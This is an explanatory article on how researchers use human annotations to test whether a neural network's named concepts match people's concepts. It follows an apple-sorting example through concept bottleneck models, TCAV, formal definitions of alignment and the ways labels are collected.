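# Using human annotations to verify that a model's concepts match human concepts

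## Why human concepts have to be inferred from labelled examples

Concept-based explanation, a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, explains a machine-learning model's decisions in terms of properties that people can recognise and name, such as "red" or "striped". These explanations help a reader understand the model only if its version of each property matches the reader's. To check this, researchers ask people to label examples, then compare the labels with the values the model computes for the same examples.

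Suppose a packing house uses a neural network to sort apples. The network receives a photograph of each apple and outputs "accept" or "reject", and a screen shows the reason for each rejection. One morning the grower reads "rejected: bruised" forty times and concludes that her pickers are dropping fruit. But the value that the screen labels "bruised" rises for any brown patch, including russeting, the rough brown skin that some varieties grow naturally. The rejections therefore continue after she retrains the pickers.

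Many older explanation methods produce a heat map of the parts of an image that mattered most, but the map highlights a brown patch whatever the patch is. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give the example of a photograph of a red sports car. The highlighted pixels don't show whether the model responded to the car, to its being red or to its being sporty. A word can settle that question, provided it means the same thing for the model and the human.

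### How named concepts get out of a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer is a list of numbers, called a learned representation, calculated from the list before it. In the apple sorter, the photograph might enter as 150,000 pixel values, pass through a middle layer of 512 numbers and leave as a single verdict. Engineers used to choose the intermediate quantities by hand, such as the share of brown pixels. In a modern network, the training procedure adjusts the network step by step to reduce errors in the final output and keeps whatever intermediate quantities help, so these quantities have no names. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes this as conceptual engineering by the network, and cites image classifiers whose middle layers came to respond to fur and to car windows although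 nobody had specified either.

One way to get named concepts into a network is to build them in, a design named by *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). Each training example is a triple (x, c, y) of an input, a list of k concept labels, and the right answer. A function g maps the input to k concept values and a function f maps those values to the prediction, so the prediction f(g(x)) depends on the input only through the k named values. An engineer can convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to k units and adding a training penalty whenever a unit differs from its label.

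Koh and colleagues did this for 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and for 11,788 bird photographs, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models graded arthritis slightly more accurately than an ordinary network (a root-mean-square error of 0.418 against 0.441). On the birds, the best one named the wrong species in 19.9% of photographs, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. The bottleneck also lets a user overrule the model's value for a concept. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can change that value and read off the new grade.

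The other way is to search a finished model's representations for concepts without changing the model, using tools called post-hoc explainers. A well-known example is TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes the steps. The researcher runs pictures with and without a concept through the network, records the activations of a layer, and fits a simple classifier that separates the two groups. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. If shifting the activations along that direction changes the prediction, the concept influences the model. Kim and colleagues used TCAV to find that a classifier relied on red to recognise fire engines.

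Unlike TCAV, which needs labelled pictures from the start, the newer sparse autoencoders learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations alone. They rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few of these directions, which are named afterwards. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) stress in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that many different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well, and that a small change in the dictionary's size or the training schedule can produce a very different one. A good fit to the model therefore cannot show which dictionary would make sense to a person. To address this, they test whether a few of the discovered directions can rebuild the concepts of a bottleneck model. They treat those concepts as only a partial reference, because human choices, biases and the limits of annotation shaped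 them.

The two routes have begun to merge. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) extracts concepts from a trained network with a sparse autoencoder and then trains a bottleneck on them. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a family of methods that get their list of concepts by prompting a language model with the class names. In each case, the user sees a number with a word attached.

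### Two observers of the same apple

Marconato, Passerini and Teso treat the machine and the person as two separate observers of one input and describe this setup with four quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the apple sorter | Who can get at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | generative factors: the real causes of the input | the knock that crushed the flesh, the ripening process, the lamp over the belt | nobody in full |
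| X | the input | the photograph | machine and person |
| Z | machine concepts: values offered to people as concepts | the number shown as "bruised" | anyone who can run the model |
| H | human concepts: properties the person recognises and names | what the grower means by "bruised", applied to this apple | the grower |

The causes G produce the input X. The sorter computes its internal representation from X, and then computes Z from that representation. Z is the layer of named units in a bottleneck model, or the set of values extracted by a post-hoc explainer. A person looks at the same X and arrives at H. H does not affect Z while the sorter is running. If H and Z are correlated across many apples, it is because both respond to the same thing in the photographs.

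In practice, H often differs from G. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a colour-blind observer, who cannot tell apart certain wavelengths of light that help to cause the image, so a factor in G has no counterpart in that person's H. Similarly, the biological processes that make an apple look ripe belong to G, but most people who buy apples have no concept of them. They do have a concept of "redness", which on this account is a feature that evolution and culture have made useful to people, and not a cause of the apple's appearance. Bruising is another example, because a knock can damage the flesh well before the skin darkens. The cause is then already in G, but a grower looking at the photograph would call the apple sound.

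Researchers like to test models on artificial images because the program that sets each object's shape, size and position already has the correct values. But those values describe the generative factors, G, and a machine concept can follow a generative factor perfectly and still mean nothing to the person reading the explanation. Marconato and colleagues raise this objection against GlanceNets, an earlier bottleneck model that Marconato helped design. They argue that it aims to capture the factors behind the data, whereas interpretability requires the user's vocabulary.

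### Why nobody can read H directly

Cognitive science has no instrument that can read the grower's concept of "bruised" directly from her mind, and no complete account of how people represent concepts. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, give this as the reason for measuring concepts indirectly. To find out what somebody meant by "finch", they asked whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin, and similar questions, using 36 different pairs of animals. They used the pattern of answers as evidence of the person's concept.

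People overcome the same difficulty with one another. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) identify two ways to communicate the notion of "red", which are to use the word or to point at something red. Their formal definition of a concept combines the two by pairing a set of descriptions T with a set of objects M, such that M contains exactly the objects that satisfy every description in T, and T contains exactly the descriptions that are true of every object in M. An image classifier like the apple sorter takes only photographs as input, so it can't use the descriptions, and we have to rely on the objects. The grower can sort photographs into bruised and sound, and we can compare the grower's results with the network's results on the same photographs.

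People can only ever label a sample of the objects. Barbiero and colleagues note that the number of cases in a full check grows exponentially with the number of input features. A picture of ten by ten pixels, each either black or white, has 2^100 possible versions, about 10^30. A person's labels are direct evidence about H only for the examples that the person saw, so H has to be inferred for the rest.

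H also varies from person to person. Marconato and colleagues contrast a doctor, who needs the term "intraepithelial" in an explanation, with a patient, who would find it unintelligible. Even people who use the same word can mean different things by it. Marti and colleagues estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants of meaning, and that people wrongly assume others share their own. An inspector who grades fruit for export and a shopper at a market stall both say "bruised", but they might not pick out the same apples.

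### Labels as measurements of a hidden quantity

A label, or annotation, is a person's recorded judgement about how a concept applies to one example. When an apple grower ticks "bruised" under a photograph, the tick depends on her concept of a bruise, but also on how sharp the picture is, how the question is worded, how many apples she has already judged and whether her finger slipped. The tick is therefore indirect evidence of her concept.

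Z is much easier to obtain than H. Anyone with the model can compute Z for a million photographs overnight and get the same numbers the next day. Evidence about H comes from paid annotators, who give one answer at a time and may answer differently the next day. So when Z conflicts with a label for an apple, either the model or the label may be wrong, and the conflict alone doesn't show which.

A label also reflects the concept of the person who gave it. Koh and colleagues estimate how well their model matches what they call "true concepts" from its concept accuracy, which is how closely its predicted concepts agree with the labels on examples held back from training. For the knee x-rays, the true concepts are what radiologists wrote down. These labels are a sensible stand-in for the reader's concepts when another radiologist reads the explanation, but not when a patient does, because they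 don't measure the patient's concepts. Marconato and colleagues raise the same concern about labels taken from existing public collections, where a familiar name may have a meaning incompatible with the user's.

### The doubt that networks learn human concepts at all

This effort is needed because a network can sort apples well without learning the concepts that a good human sorter uses. Many machine-learning researchers have believed, more or less, that a network must learn those concepts to perform well. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023), a critique of explainable-AI research, lists this belief among the field's misconceptions, and several philosophers of science have argued against it.

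Freiesleben gives the most detailed argument. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By his definition, part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if removing or altering that part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. He argues that networks must learn some general and reliable features, because parts of a network trained for one task work well on others, and that the TCAV results suggest people share some of these features. But adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice, change the model's output completely, for example from "panda" to "gibbon". Networks evidently also use patterns, such as fine textures, that predict the right answer in ordinary pictures but that people do not use. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably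 learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that most of the concepts useful for pure prediction are non-human.

He is more critical of the claim that single units store human concepts. An influential study by David Bau and colleagues compared the image region where a unit was most active with the region an annotator had outlined, and counted the unit as a detector of the concept if the overlap exceeded 4% of their combined area. Even the best examples shown reached only about 30%, and in one network up to 37 separate units qualified as detectors of "airplane". This is strong evidence against a one-to-one match between units and concepts, but weaker evidence that the concept is absent, since a network could spread it over many units.

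Koh and colleagues trained ordinary networks without concept labels, then tried to predict the concepts from linear combinations of the networks' activations. The error was higher than for a bottleneck model, at 0.680 against 0.527 for the x-rays and 9.3% against 3.4% for the bird attributes. The ordinary networks graded knees about as well as the bottleneck model, but the radiologists' concepts were harder to recover from them. A more complicated formula might have recovered more.

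Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, suggests that such networks might instead contain functional concept proxies, which are substructures that sometimes give a network abilities like those that concepts give people. He warns that some of these proxies may track features that human researchers cannot make out. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) raises a more basic doubt, about whether a network's parts represent anything at all. On accounts of science that require people to interpret a model's parts before those parts can represent anything, ordinary deep networks don't qualify, because people don't usually interpret their parts.

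These arguments remove a presumption, but they do not show that a particular network lacks a particular concept. The fire-engine classifier, for example, apparently did respond to red. Freiesleben also draws his evidence mostly from models trained to predict given answers, and expects more from models that generate images or text. Part of the doubt does not apply to a bottleneck model, because its training pushes it towards named concepts, but it learns to reproduce the labels. Finding out whether the apple sorter contains anything that follows the grower's "bruised" requires examining that sorter.

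### From labels to a verdict

For the sorter, the people whose concepts matter first look at several hundred photographs and record whether each apple is red and whether it is bruised. Somebody then corrects slips and decides what to do where the labellers disagree. Next, the researcher runs the same photographs through the model and looks for an internal value that tracks each set of labels. If one tracks "bruised", the researcher gives it that name, a step that Marconato and colleagues call name transfer. (The units of a bottleneck model are already named, so there this step checks whether the names are accurate.) Finally, the researcher judges whether the match is good enough. Marconato and colleagues say that the tolerable mismatch depends on the application, and a packing house can presumably tolerate more than a hospital.

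An error at one step of this sequence carries into the later steps. If the labellers counted russeting as bruising, a value that matches their labels perfectly will still lead the grower to blame her pickers for marks they didn't cause.

Researchers call a good match between machine and human concepts "alignment", meaning roughly that each machine concept follows a single human concept and changes with it in a way the person can anticipate. In most discussions of AI, the word instead refers to value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes this as a continuing process of interaction around values that compete and change. A system can have one kind of alignment without the other. For example, the sorter could share the grower's concept of "bruised" exactly and still throw away lightly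 marked apples that she would have sold for juice.

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and machines must share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), studies machines that infer what a person wants from what the person does. It shows that a machine can get the person's values systematically wrong if it ignores the person's concepts. If a machine's only relevant concept was "brown" and it watched an apple grower throw out bruised fruit, it could conclude that she dislikes all brown apples, including russets.

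## What it means for a machine's concepts to match a person's

We need a more exact definition of a match to decide whether the sorter's concept of "bruised" is the same as the grower's. Marconato and colleagues give one in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (*Entropy*, 2023). They start from name transfer and ask how a person could work out which of her names belongs to which of the machine's values.

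In one thought experiment, an apple grower has a knob for each of her concepts and a display of the machine's values. When she turns the "bruised" knob, a bruise spreads across the apple while its colour, size and everything else stay the same. If one number on the display rises as she turns that knob and doesn't change when she turns the others, she can call that number "bruised". Turning a knob represents an intervention, which means forcing one quantity to a new value regardless of its usual causes. Nobody has such knobs for real apples, so people usually use labelled examples instead.

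In its basic form, the definition assumes that each of the person's concepts can change without changing the others, even if a common cause makes them correlated. For example, apples picked late might be both redder and more bruised, so redness and bruising would be correlated in the photographs, but an intervention such as dropping an apple would bruise it without making it redder.

### The definition

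A machine's concepts are aligned with a person's if each of them has the form

Z_j = μ_j(H_π(j), N_j)

Here j numbers the machine values that ought to mean something to the person. π is a lookup table from machine values to human concepts. If the number on the screen is Z_3 and the grower's concept of a bruise is H_1, then π(3) = 1. The function μ_j turns the amount of bruising into the machine's number. N_j is independent random noise, which leaves room for small variations such as those that arise when a network learns a concept. Two conditions apply:

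- D1: as long as H_π(j) stays fixed, Z_j does not change, even if somebody forces the other concepts to new values. The table π must also cover every human concept in question, so that none lacks a machine counterpart.
- D2: averaged over the noise, Z_j is monotonic in H_π(j), meaning that it always rises as the human concept rises, or always falls.

*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) gave an earlier version of the definition, without the noise. Both papers write their formulas for generative factors that the user understands, but the 2023 paper adds that the definition works equally well if the person's concepts, H, replace those factors.

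To illustrate the conditions, let b be the bruised area of an apple and r its russeted area, both in square centimetres as the grower would judge them. No apple has more than 4 cm² of bruising. The table compares three formulas the sorter might use for the number it shows as "bruised".

| Bruised area b | Russeted area r | Squared value, b² | Brown-patch value, b + r | Hump-shaped value, b(4 − b) |
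|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The squared value meets both conditions. It exaggerates large bruises, but it rises whenever the bruise grows and russeting doesn't affect it, so the grower can learn to read it. The brown-patch value fails D1 because it is 3 both for an apple with a 3 cm² bruise and for a sound apple with a russet patch of that size. The hump-shaped value meets D1 because it depends on bruising alone, but it fails D2. It rises until the bruise reaches 2 cm² and then falls, so the worst apple in the table gets the same number as a perfect one.

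D1 also excludes influences that the person has no concept of. A value that mixed bruising with a quirk of the camera's sensor would fail, even though the grower has no name for the quirk. Stray information of either kind is called concept leakage, and Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned concepts are free of it. Duplicates are harmless, so the screen could show both b² and 5b, since the grower could trace each back to bruising.

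### Why disentanglement is weaker than alignment

Researchers have often linked interpretability to disentanglement, the property that each machine value carries information about at most one underlying factor. The formal version is a worst-case test. A machine value depends on bruising alone if, for a bruise of any fixed size, such as 2 cm², even the most disruptive changes to the apple's other properties leave the value unchanged. Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement in this sense is equivalent to D1.

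The test allows any function from bruising to the machine's number, so the hump-shaped value passes. So would a value that gave every bruise size its own arbitrary code number. That value would preserve all the information about bruise size, but the grower couldn't tell what 7.3 meant or guess how a slightly larger bruise would change it. D2 excludes both values, which is why alignment is strictly stronger than disentanglement.

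Alignment includes disentanglement, so it is at least as hard to achieve. *GlanceNets* cites a theoretical result that a model cannot reliably reach disentanglement from unlabelled data alone, and concludes that the same holds for alignment. The 2023 paper adds an exception for models with strong assumptions built into their design. Other models need labels, or some weaker hint about the concepts, during training.

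Training a model on concept labels does not guarantee that its concepts match a person's either. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines alignment as requiring only that concepts correspond to constructs people can understand, and treats bottleneck models trained on concept labels as always meeting this requirement. Marconato and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained with full concept labels still picked up information about other concepts. Those models would meet the looser definition of alignment but fail D1.

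### How strict the second condition should be

D2 allows a value that falls steadily as the bruise spreads. This hardly matters to a person turning knobs, because she sees the number drop and knows how to read it. But a grower who sees "bruised: 2" on a screen needs to know whether 2 is good or bad.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) defines what a word means to a person by the set of changes that make it apply more strongly, such as enlarging an apple in the case of "size". To match the person's concept, the machine's value must go up under every one of those changes. The amount doesn't matter, since units of measurement are arbitrary even among people. On this account, a value that falls as a bruise spreads would be a poor match for "bruised", though it might match "unbruised". Such a reversal can easily go unnoticed. In an example from *Foundations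 of Interpretable Models*, by Barbiero and colleagues, a set of "Latin" concepts translates consistently into "English" ones even though their meanings are the opposite of what the words suggest. To correct this, someone has to compare the two sets and swap the names "unum" and "nulla".

*Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) relaxes D2 instead. It allows any invertible function (one that can be run backwards) between a machine variable and its concept, and learns the conversion from labelled examples. The user can then read the converted value. This makes little difference for a smoothly varying quantity, because a continuous function of one number is invertible only if it always rises or always falls. It makes more difference for categories such as apple variety, which have no natural order, so "always rises" has no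 natural meaning for them. A fixed code for each variety is still easy to convert. The approach assumes that earlier training has already separated the underlying variables from one another, which is most of what D1 requires.

In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) define a concept without reference to a person, as a direction in a space of hidden variables. All images that show red at a given intensity lie on one flat slice across the "red" direction. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, a learner can recover such concepts except for their order, scale and zero point. D2 allows all of these differences. But the learner finds the concepts by comparing a general collection of images with filtered ones, such as a set containing only dark red objects. The "red" it recovers therefore depends on who filtered the images, and that may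 not be the person reading the explanation.

### Concepts that come in groups

Some representations are easy to read and still fail D1. Suppose the grower describes a bruise's position by how far right and how far up it is from the centre of the apple, while the sorter stores polar coordinates (the distance from the centre and the angle). A bruise 1.5 cm to the right and 2 cm up is 2.5 cm from the centre, at an angle of about 53 degrees. If it were level with the centre instead, only the grower's height value would change, but both of the sorter's values would change, to 1.5 cm and zero degrees. Each machine value responds to two human concepts, although the sorter's pair of numbers locates the bruise as well as the grower's pair does.

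Marconato and colleagues handle such cases with block-wise alignment. They divide the human concepts and the machine concepts into non-overlapping groups and apply D1 to whole groups. Each machine group may depend on only one human group, but the values inside a group may mix freely. This also works for categories. For example, a model often represents variety with a set of switches, one per variety, with exactly one switched on. The whole set then corresponds to the single concept "variety".

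D2 also needs replacing, because a group of values has no single direction of increase. The new condition requires the map between the groups to be invertible on average, so that the machine's values determine the person's. The map must also be simulatable, meaning that the person can understand how it works and predict how changes in her concepts will change the machine's values. A map that rotates and shifts a set of coordinates and then rescales each axis would meet both requirements. A conformal map, which can bend a grid into curves while preserving the angles at which its lines cross, is invertible but may be too hard to follow.

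This second part makes the definition depend on psychology again. For single concepts, monotonicity is a cautious proxy for what people can follow, and a researcher can test for it without asking anyone whether the map makes sense. Groups of concepts have no such proxy. Distance and angle may feel natural to a ship's navigator but not to an apple picker. People's intuitions also determine which concepts can sensibly share a group. If a model mixed "nose shape" with "sky colour", a user would struggle to work out how, even if the mixture were invertible. In the preprint of their paper, Marconato and colleagues call this compatibility "fundamentally a psychological issue" and suggest measuring simulatability with user studies. Such a study might show people the sorter's numbers for a bruise in several positions, then ask them to predict the numbers for a new position. Labels alone could not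 show whether a person can follow the conversion, because they record only where she thinks the bruise is.

### Concepts that affect one another

The discussion so far has treated concepts as independent, but many are causally related. Heating an iron bar, for example, changes its colour. Marconato and colleagues argue that such relations are part of what the words mean. Someone who knows that heat changes the colour of metal would not call a machine's variable "temperature" if changing it had no similar effect on the machine's "colour".

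This complicates disentanglement. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) points out that the usual measures assume the factors are known and that each ideally has its own dimension, and that good disentanglement is unattainable when the concepts themselves are entangled. Block-wise alignment avoids part of the problem because it allows causal relations between groups. Suppose a machine stores the bar's temperature twice, in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, and its colour once. Heating the bar changes all three values, because heat changes the bar's colour. Painting it changes only the colour value. If the paint keeps the colour constant while the smith heats the bar, only the two temperature values change. The machine's values reproduce the causal relation because each follows its own human concept, and the machine needs no link of its own between temperature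 and colour.

The missing link matters when a user edits the machine's values directly, as a radiologist does when she overrules a bottleneck model's "bone spur". If a user raises the machine's temperature value by hand, its colour value does not change, even though both values are aligned with the person's concepts. Marconato and colleagues conclude that alignment does not guarantee successful name transfer if the machine's internal causal structure is very different from the person's. They propose a stronger property for this situation, based on causal abstraction. It requires that changing the person's concept and then reading off the machine's values gives the same result as making the corresponding change inside the machine and letting its effects spread.

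Conflicts between concepts may also mean that one is missing from the list. *Concept frustration* (2026) describes concepts in a machine's own representations that make known concepts relate to each other in ways that contradict what people expect. These "frustrating" concepts made supervised concept models less accurate and less interpretable. Adding them to the list made the human and machine versions consistent again. So when a model with a fixed list of named concepts matches people poorly on one of them, adding another concept may improve the match.

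### Whether alignment is enough, and whether it is needed

Alignment is not sufficient for understanding. The grower could misread an explanation even if every value on her screen were perfectly aligned. Marconato and colleagues list inattention, confusion and information overload as possible reasons, and say that how an explanation is presented matters about as much as its contents. *The Standard Interpretable Model* makes the user's limits a separate requirement. Nobody could use a rule with a thousand conditions, even if every concept in it were aligned.

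Perfect alignment may not be necessary either. Some argue that slight differences in meaning rarely cause trouble, since people often communicate well without fully agreeing on what their words mean. Marconato and colleagues cite Marti and colleagues' study of word meanings to support this, and *Avoiding Conflict* similarly argues that speakers can coordinate without conceptual agreement. But Marti and colleagues themselves conclude that unnoticed differences in meaning probably get in the way of political and social discussion. People can also ask each other what they meant, whereas the packing-house screen only shows "bruised". And whether a difference is slight depends on how often it comes up. Counting russeting as bruising is a small departure from the grower's concept, but it led her to retrain her pickers unnecessarily.

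The other argument, that alignment need not hold everywhere, is more convincing. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies apples as ripe or unripe. Only the concepts that appear in its explanations have to match the user's, and perhaps only some of their values, such as red but not blue. The definition can similarly be limited to the inputs that occur. In a packing house that handles only smooth-skinned apples, r is always zero, so the brown-patch value b + r equals b and is perfectly aligned. It stops being aligned when the first russets arrive, but the grower would see no warning of this on the screen.

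### Alignment and faithfulness

An explanation can use a concept exactly as the reader does and still be wrong about the model. Suppose the sorter rejects small apples, but its internal values also contain information about bruising. A post-hoc explainer could extract a value that perfectly matches what the grower means by "bruised" and display it next to every rejection. The grower would understand this explanation, but it would be false. Marconato and colleagues therefore separate alignment, which relates the explanation's concepts to the person's, from faithfulness, which relates the explanation's concepts to the model's internal values.

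The opposite failure is also possible. If the brown-patch value determines which apples the sorter rejects, then "rejected: bruised" is faithful to the model but not aligned with the grower's concept. Bottleneck models are particularly open to this failure because their design makes predictions pass through the named values but does not ensure that the names are right.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* includes a requirement close to faithfulness: a change that leaves every concept unchanged must also leave the prediction unchanged. Turning an apple upside down changes neither its roundness nor its size, so a classifier that relies on those two concepts should give the same answer. The mathematical version compares gradients, which describe how the prediction and each concept value respond to small changes in the input. Locally, the gradient of the prediction must be a combination of the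 gradients of the concepts. A researcher can calculate all of these from the model without human labels, and a classifier could pass even if every one of its concepts were misnamed.

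## How people's concepts are recorded as labels

Checking the names requires people's judgements. The packing house could collect the grower's judgements in at least five ways, and the table shows what each would record for a red apple with a small bruise near the stalk.

| Form of annotation | What the grower does | What the file stores |
|---|---|---|
| Presence or absence | ticks the words on a list that apply | red: yes; bruised: yes; russeted: no |
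| Graded confidence | ticks the words and marks how sure she is | bruised: yes, "probably" |
| Outlined region | draws a line round the bruise | the pixels inside the line, with the word "bruise" |
| Odd one out | looks at three apples and picks the one least like the other two | which apple she picked |
| Free naming | describes the apple in her own words | "red, a bit knocked near the stalk" |

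### Ticks and degrees of confidence

*SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of 3,886 skin photographs from two public collections. Two dermatologists first agreed on 48 terms that their profession uses to describe skin, such as "plaque", "scale" and "erosion". One dermatologist with six years' experience then marked the terms that applied to each photograph. The instructions did not explain each term in detail, because dermatologists learn them in training.

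These labels record one specialist's concepts, and shared training is the main reason to expect other specialists to mean the same. Daneshjou and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, a dermatologist who could see the existing labels on 323 of the photographs agreed with 1,056 of the 1,082 ticks, or 97.6%. This was a lenient test, because accepting an answer is easier than reaching it independently, and the reviewer judged only the ticks, not the terms left unticked. Two dermatologists then labelled 956 photographs independently, and their answers matched the originals 94% of the time. This figure may overstate agreement if it counts boxes that both people left empty. The photographs in the first test had only about three ticks each, and two dermatologists who each ticked three terms, with none in common, would still match on 42 of the 48 boxes, or 88%.

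If an annotator leaves a term's box empty, the term may not apply, or she may have been unable to tell or overlooked it. Longer lists seem to make oversights more common. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most looked at pictures and marked each concept on a list as present or absent. People given 8 concepts found 71.7% of those in the picture on average, compared with 61.0% for 16 and 56.8% for 32. Their answers were checked against earlier annotators' labels, so some apparent misses may be cases where the two groups understood a concept differently. The longer lists may also have contained harder concepts.

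Some terms are hard to apply to a photograph. Dermatologists call a flat mark a macule if it is less than 1 cm across and a patch if it is larger. Daneshjou and colleagues acknowledge that judging size from a picture is subjective, so some of these labels are noisy even though the definition is exact.

Ticks don't record amounts either, so it is hard to use them to test whether a machine value rises steadily with the human concept (condition D2). Suppose the machine value is b(4 − b), where b is the bruised area in cm². A sound apple scores 0, and apples with bruises of 1, 2 and 3 cm² score 3, 4 and 3. These scores seem to match yes-or-no labels perfectly, because every bruised apple scores higher than the sound one. The grower would have to record the size of each bruise to show that the value starts to fall after 2 cm².

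Some datasets also record how sure the annotator was. The best-known example is CUB, the source of the bird photographs in Koh and colleagues' bottleneck experiments. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes how CUB was extended from an earlier collection. Mechanical Turk workers answered multiple-choice questions about each bird's features, such as the shape of its bill. They marked each answer "definitely", "probably" or "guessing", or marked the feature as not visible. The dataset stores the options as 312 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph.

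The "not visible" level separates a bird without a red belly from a bird whose belly is out of sight. "Guessing" is harder to interpret because a worker might choose it when the photograph is blurred, when they don't know what a "dagger" bill is, or when the bill falls between two shapes. The last case would help to show where the worker's concept ends, but the file stores all three as "guessing". Confidence also doesn't measure how much of a feature is present, since a grower can be certain that an apple is slightly bruised.

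Koh and colleagues replaced the workers' individual answers for each photograph with the majority labels for its species, and kept only the attributes that were typical of at least ten species. This removes many mistakes, but a photograph of a bird facing the camera can then have a label for the colour of its back. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, warn that labels in CUB and in AwA2, a similar collection of animal photographs, may not match the individual image. They add that images are often cropped at random during training, so an image can keep its beak-colour label after the beak has been cropped out. Species-wide labels are also a weak test of alignment, because a model could match them by recognising the species and reproducing its usual attributes.

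### Outlines

An outline shows which part of the picture a word refers to. Suppose an apple has both a bruise and a russet patch. A tick for "bruised" agrees with the sorter whether the sorter responded to the bruise or the russet patch. If the grower outlines the bruise, a researcher can check which of the two the sorter's value is active on.

Broden is the standard collection of outlined concepts. David Bau and colleagues assembled it from several older datasets for their study of single units. It contains 63,305 images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Many of the labels apply to individual pixels, which the study's overlap test requires.

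Outlines work best for things with edges. A scene such as "bedroom" fills the whole picture, and nobody can outline the part of a car that is "sporty", so for these concepts an outline gives no more information than a tick showing that the concept is present. Outlines also don't record severity, since a deep bruise and a shallow one can cover the same pixels.

Merging datasets is also difficult because each has its own vocabulary. Ramaswamy and colleagues worked with two of Broden's sources, ADE20k and Pascal. ADE20k's labels include "autobus" and "plant", whereas Pascal's include "bus" and "potted plant". "Autobus" and "bus" mean the same thing, but "plant" is broader than "potted plant" because it also covers a tree in a field.

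### Similarity judgements and free description

The odd-one-out task doesn't require anyone to choose the words in advance, as ticks and outlines usually do. Suppose the grower sees a bruised red apple, a bruised green apple and an undamaged red apple. If she picks the green one as the odd one out, she has probably grouped the apples by colour. If she picks the undamaged one, she has probably grouped them by damage. One choice reveals little, but hundreds can show which properties matter to her, including some she has no word for.

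THINGS is a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. It includes about 4.7 million choices that Martin Hebart and colleagues collected by asking online workers to pick the odd one out of three objects. The objects can form more than a billion groups of three, so the choices cover less than half a percent of them, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the rest. The model placed every object on 66 scales, which the researchers then interpreted as properties such as being metallic or related to food.

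In this method, people name the scales last, and they may misread one. The scales describe how thousands of people collectively judge similarity, so they are weak evidence of what one reader means by a word. The workers also compared different kinds of object, so their choices would not help to check "bruised". The packing house would need its own groups of three apples, chosen so that some differ in bruising and little else.

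Free naming records concepts in the annotator's own words. According to Labelbox's *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011) Dataset*, researchers later collected ten one-sentence descriptions of each CUB photograph, again from Mechanical Turk workers. Descriptions can include concepts that were not on any list. If the grower keeps writing "russet" under certain photographs, the packing house learns that she distinguishes russets from bruises and that its list needs both words.

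In free naming, people describe what strikes them. If a grower doesn't mention a bruise, the apple may have no bruise, or she may have found its colour more interesting. The researcher also has to decide whether "knocked", "dented" and "bruised" express the same concept, and this brings in the researcher's own concepts. Free naming is therefore more useful for drawing up a list of concepts than for testing a model against that list.

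### Choosing the examples

The researcher also chooses the probe set, the examples on which to compare the labels with the model's values. Ramaswamy and colleagues observe that researchers have made this choice almost entirely according to which collections have concept labels. To find out how much the choice matters, they studied a ResNet18, a fairly small image network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained it twice with the same methods, changing only the probe set, from 19,733 ADE20k images to 10,103 Pascal images.

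The explanations differed greatly between ADE20k and Pascal. One method explains a prediction as a weighted sum of labelled concepts. Its main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Bau and colleagues' method for naming single units gave very different names to 60 of the 123 units tested. For example, it named one unit "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

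The third method, TCAV, finds a direction in the model's activations for each concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the directions from the two probe sets for each of 32 concepts using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was only about 0.08, although the directions detected their concepts reasonably well within their own probe sets. The two directions for "rock" may still respond to the same thing, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions many directions can separate the same two groups of pictures. Even so, the low similarity means that a good match on one probe set is not enough to identify a single direction as the model's "rock".

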